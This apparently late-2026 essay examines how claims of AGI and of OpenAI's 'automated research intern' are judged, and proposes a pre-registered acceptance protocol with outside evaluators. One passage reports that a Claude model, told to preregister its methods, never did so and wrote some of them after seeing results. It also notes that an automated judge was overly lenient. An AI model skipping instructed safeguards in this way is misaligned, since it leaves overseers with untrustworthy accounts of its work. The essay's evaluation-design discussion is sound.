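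The same newsletter describes how OpenAI added a second standard for AGI to the one in its charter. A 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026, the two companies agreed that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Brockman could therefore say "we're there" without ending those payments or having to meet either earlier standard.

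### What the evaluators found

ARC Prize, whose test supplied OpenAI's most striking score, declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement within the test's games, using about 52 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. But "any skill" covers far more than games with fixed rules. ARC Prize had already said in March, when it released the test, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

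Astra's results on broader tests were less dramatic. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the results of many evaluations into one number. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 61.2, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If this index measured progress towards AGI, Astra would have been barely closer than its predecessor and further away than three Anthropic models.

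Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Astra did better on Artificial Analysis's hallucination test, with a rate of 51 per cent compared with Sol's 92 per cent. A claim that Astra reached AGI and Sol did not must therefore rest on particular abilities, such as exploring unfamiliar environments, where Astra did much better than Sol.

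The AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests researchers had proposed and found that some had never been run on Astra. For the Turing test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

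### Newer models

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, stated his criterion for AGI before giving a verdict, which Brockman and Huang had not done. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

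Mollick judged that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. He asked it for original research, and it found that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 per cent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to preregister its methods, or publish them before seeing the results, but it never published them and wrote some of them after getting earlier results.

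This is one early user's opinion, and he says nobody has fully checked the paper. But his examples explain how a system can do months of expert work in an afternoon and still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

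The most impressive result that month was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, prepared the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November. According to Inc. Russia, it had more than 17 million lines of Lean code and passed the main independent technical checks within a week, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, had not yet accepted it.

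If the proof holds up, it might count as evidence at the level Chen and colleagues call superhuman, although a person did part of the work. Yet Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", responded to this and other results by raising his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. He evidently thinks a system can help prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics without being AGI.

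### Are the sceptics moving the goalposts?

Some people will suspect that Legg's caution is another case of moving the goalposts, where sceptics decide that a test was never any good once a machine passes it. Chen and colleagues complain that critics demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which we don't require of individual people.

After a machine passes a test, a critic may say that the test wasn't enough. Sometimes the test really was too weak, but the critic may also be raising the bar only because a machine passed it. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask what the critic would have concluded if the machine had failed.

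Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is general. Suppose also that a general system would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a narrow one would pass it half the time. By the rules of probability, a pass should raise the critic's estimate to about 17 per cent, and a failure should lower it to about 1 per cent. The critic can fairly give a failure much more weight than a pass, but can't dismiss the pass entirely. If narrow systems passed only 5 per cent of the time, a pass should raise the estimate to about 68 per cent.

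The question is then how often a narrow system would pass the test, and a critic needs evidence of this besides the pass itself, since it would be circular to call the test weak just because a machine that isn't general passed it. With Deep Blue there was plenty of other evidence, because it could do almost nothing except play chess. There is also good evidence against the five-minute Turing test, since GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its prompt told it to act like a shy 19-year-old, although this didn't make it more intelligent.

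It also matters when the critic first made the objection. The argument about look-up tables is much older than today's language models, so nobody invented it to exclude them. But a critic who rejects every possible test in advance can never be proved wrong, so we should also ask what result would change the critic's mind. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

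Finally, we can apply the new standard to people. A definition based on ordinary human ability can't require making a scientific revolution, because that would exclude nearly everyone, but it could require remembering last week's instructions, since that would exclude very few.

ARC Prize has a good defence for replacing its test twice as scores rose, although doing so looks suspicious. It stated the limits of ARC-AGI-3 beforehand, found signs that models had trained on similar puzzles, and used tasks that people can do. However, it looks for tasks that people can do and current systems can't, so each new version is likely to start with low scores. A low score on the next version would show a remaining gap, but it would not undo Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3.

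Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning "has slipped". In 1970, according to Scientific American, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A sceptic who says that AGI must be able to do physical work is asking for something on Minsky's list. Chen and colleagues leave out physical work, as does Mollick, which is reasonable for measuring intellectual work but makes AGI easier to reach.

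## Who should judge success, and what should be fixed beforehand?

A company can avoid arguing about what AGI means by setting itself a narrower goal. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would rather define an automated AI researcher and build one by March 2028 than look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. He also set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had one.

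### The research intern

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman, in the livestream that introduced the goal, said only that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September. He also wrote that OpenAI aimed to run its automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and that it might "totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He gave a name, a date and an amount of hardware, but didn't say which tasks the assistant had to do, how often it had to succeed or how much human help it could have.

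By March 2026, the goal included a task length. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's September announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), kept this task length and defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". It did not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

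So OpenAI did not add the few days at the last minute to fit its results. The amount of human direction is more of a problem, because OpenAI had not publicly settled it beforehand and could choose how to read the original goal after seeing what its agents could do. Human interns work under direction, so the September definition is a fair reading. A stricter reading, in which the intern gets a task on Monday and hands in the result on Thursday without help, would also have been fair.

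OpenAI published several kinds of evidence:

- **Agent time.** By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, the figure was below one.
- **Spending.** The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
- **Experiments.** Active experimenters ran more experiments each than at any time since January 2025.
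- **Requests for help.** Researchers posted less often in one of the main channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding help sessions.
- **Success rates.** An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.
- **Interventions.** Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

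Only the success rates and interventions are directly relevant to the definition. Agent time measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but OpenAI had not measured output. The rise in experiments is hard to interpret because OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025.

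The success rates are the right kind of evidence, but four to eight hours is at most one working day, and the definition includes tasks of a few days. The announcement's text gives no figure for tasks that long.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks, and the classifier finds 480 successes, 120 failures and 400 unclear results. Leaving out the unclear results gives a success rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48 to 88 per cent. Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and probably kept for themselves the ones they expected agents to fail.

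The interventions don't refute the claim, because the definition allows human direction. A researcher may only have told the agent to use a different dataset, as a supervisor might tell an intern, or may have done part of the intern's job by finding the bug that had stopped the agent. OpenAI doesn't say how common each kind of intervention was, and it calls its measurements preliminary. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it from this evidence.

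### Anthropic's index

On 17 September, Anthropic published its own measurement, the R&D Automation Index, without declaring that it had reached a goal. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

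Anthropic used another organisation's scale, which made it harder to define the levels to suit its results. But Anthropic still applied the scale itself, to Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models helped rate the work. Models can go through far more records than people, but they may be too generous. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge accepted more than twice as many projects as people did. People can check for this by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings.

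AI's share of the work can also rise without it taking over anything people used to do. Suppose people led 99 pieces of work in February and Claude led one. If people led the same 99 in August and Claude led 35, mostly small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude's share would rise from 1 to 26 per cent. The index is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic works than of whether Claude could replace a particular researcher.

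### The contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to agree on a test beforehand. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until AGI, so OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by disputing the declaration. Their 2023 agreement reportedly used $100 billion in profit as the threshold for AGI.

Unlike general intelligence, profit has established measures, but a company might earn $100 billion from a narrow system that places advertisements, or build a general system and lose money on it. If the reported wording is right, the systems only had to be capable of generating the profit, so the two companies could still have disagreed about the profit forecast.

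Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but did not name the panel's members or specify a test. The panel would start work only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but do nothing about a delayed one.

The same agreement made Microsoft's rights depend less on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. According to the programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the clause's history on his blog, the company's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. In February 2026, the companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

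Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement to end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments in 2030, whether or not AGI had been achieved. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that the amendment also lets OpenAI offer all its services through any cloud provider. The panel apparently never had to judge a declaration of AGI.

A fixed date probably appealed to both companies because they don't need an expert panel to decide whether 2030 has arrived. But they also had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI had already made deals with Amazon and Google's cloud businesses. We therefore can't conclude that they found AGI impossible to judge.

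### A bet between opponents

Opponents can also agree on criteria without a contract. Gary Marcus, who doubts that generative AI will lead to AGI, and Miles Brundage, who expects rapid progress, turned their list of ten tasks into a bet at odds of 10 to 1. At those odds, the person risking the larger stake must be right 91 per cent of the time to break even.

A bet like this guards against badly chosen tasks, because one side has a reason to object to tasks that are too easy and the other to tasks that are too hard, and both have to object before the results are in. Marcus and Brundage also left the verdict to judges with broad discretion. This helps with tasks such as understanding a film, where the best answer to a question about an ambiguous ending may be that nobody can be sure.

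Readers still found gaps in the criteria. One pointed out that the terms did not clearly require a system to repeat a success, so a fluke might count. A system that writes an acceptable legal brief 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one in 50 attempts. Another reader noted that 10,000 lines of code could be a simple website or the core of an operating system.

Others objected that three of the tasks require work good enough to win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize. A system that failed only those three would complete seven tasks, one short of the eight Brundage needs, so he could lose the bet even if a system could do everything on the list that an ordinary professional can. The two men ensured that neither could later change the terms alone, but that does not make the terms a good definition of AGI.

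### Outsiders inside the laboratories

An outside judge can find mistakes that a company has missed. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic was arguing that its system could not do something, so outside judges can be useful for checking denials as well as claims of success.

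In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic later said that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence from the company, enough access and the freedom to publish.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to meeting them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

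Independence is harder to establish for another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already had a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

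OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

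These limits would matter in a test of the research intern, because an assessor who meets only approved staff may never hear from the researcher whose agent wasted three days. But none of the four assessors has been assigned to check whether OpenAI has a research intern. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their assignments concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

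### An acceptance protocol

A builder can make a claim of success checkable by writing an acceptance protocol before the test. Aguilera Briones' audit covers who writes, certifies and may revise a definition, and the protocol adds the details of the test. The table shows a protocol that OpenAI could have published in October 2025, next to what it did publish. The numbers are only examples.

| Item | Possible entry for the research intern | What OpenAI published |
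|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher two to four days | A name in October 2025, a task length by March 2026, and a full definition with the result |
| Task population | 100 tasks, drawn at random from all those of this kind that researchers plan for August 2026 | Tasks that researchers chose to give to agents |
| Threshold for each task | Judges rate the work at least as good as a junior researcher's | A verdict of success, where the classifier could establish the outcome |
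| Required reliability | More than half of such tasks, which means at least 59 successes out of 100 | No required success rate |
| Harness and permitted help | The company's usual tools, and up to 30 minutes of a supervisor's time per task, with every message logged | The usual tools, with interventions in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks |
| Human baseline | Junior researchers do the same tasks with the same supervision but no AI agents | Estimates of how long a person would take |
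| Judges | Two outside researchers who don't know whether a person or the system did the work | An AI classifier |
| Reporting | All 100 results, with unclear ones counted as failures | Trends that exclude unclear results |
| Result that counts as failure | 41 successes or fewer | None |

The pass mark is 59 rather than 51 to allow for luck. A system that really succeeds half the time has only about a 4 per cent chance of reaching 59, while one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is almost certain to. By the same reasoning, 41 or fewer successes would be good evidence that the true rate is below half. A result from 42 to 58 would be inconclusive, and the company could not announce success.

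More than half is a low standard, but it may be enough for an intern whose supervisor can easily spot bad work. A team that wants to leave a system alone for a week should set a much higher standard, and will need more trials to show that the system meets it. The 30-minute limit is equally arbitrary, but setting it beforehand prevents a team from deciding after a success that three hours of help was normal supervision.

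Judges may recognise an AI system's style even if nobody tells them who did the work, so the team should ask them to guess whether a person or the AI did it. If they guess right much more often than chance, the team can't treat the ratings as blind. Somebody should also check the list of planned tasks before the random draw, because a manager could leave the awkward ones off it.

OpenAI may have set stricter criteria internally, but it did not publish a success rate on a defined set of tasks lasting a few days, so readers cannot tell whether its claim passes this test. OpenAI could still run the test, perhaps with METR or another outsider choosing the tasks and judging the results.

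The same nine items would work for a claim of AGI, but the task population would be much harder to define. It would have to include every kind of work the team's definition covers, and the team would need a separate result for each kind so that a high score in programming could not hide a low one in medical diagnosis.

### Cost, secrecy and ageing criteria

Such tests would be a serious expense for a university group, but not for a large company. If each of the 100 tasks takes a junior researcher three days, the human baseline takes 300 working days. Two judges who each spend half a day on every task add another 100. At $2,000 a day, the total is $800,000. A university group might have to use fewer tasks and make a weaker claim. A company with 1,000 researchers, each using $600 of computation a day on agents, would spend as much on that computation in less than two days.

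Who pays the judge also matters, because a judge who depends on the builder for future income has a reason to be lenient. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the problem with outside evaluation is partly money. Evaluators with their own funding avoid depending on the builder. Otherwise the builder can pay the full fee before the test, although a judge who hopes for another contract may still be lenient.

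Companies also have secrets to protect. A list of OpenAI's planned research tasks would be valuable to its competitors, and Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. But the builder can publish the rules and results while showing the tasks only to the judges. METR's right to dispute redactions is a sensible compromise, because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether the judge thinks it matters.

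If even the rules are secret, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the protocol before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from the document, and any later change would give a different code. When the company releases the protocol, outsiders can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the original. The company could still cheat by publishing the hashes of ten protocols and releasing only the one it passed, so outsiders should keep track of every hash it publishes.

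Staff also need to know what they may tell the judges. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to volunteer that a test went badly, so the company should give them written permission to speak to the judges.

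The most difficult objection is that criteria can become outdated before the test. OpenAI set its goal more than ten months before the deadline, and a benchmark can go from very hard to nearly useless in that time. This is a good reason to fix the rule for choosing tasks instead of the tasks themselves, as the example does by drawing tasks from whatever researchers plan for August 2026.

A fresh sample, however, may be harder than earlier ones. OpenAI points out that as agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. If testers draw only from the work that people still do, a system could improve every month and keep getting the same score. A team could avoid this by testing on two sets of tasks, one drawn at the start and kept secret, and one drawn just before the test.

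Sometimes a criterion turns out to be wrong, for example because half the tasks are impossible. The team should then be able to change it, but only with a dated explanation and the agreement of someone who does not gain from the result. If the team already knows how the system scored, it should publish the verdict under both the old and new criteria.
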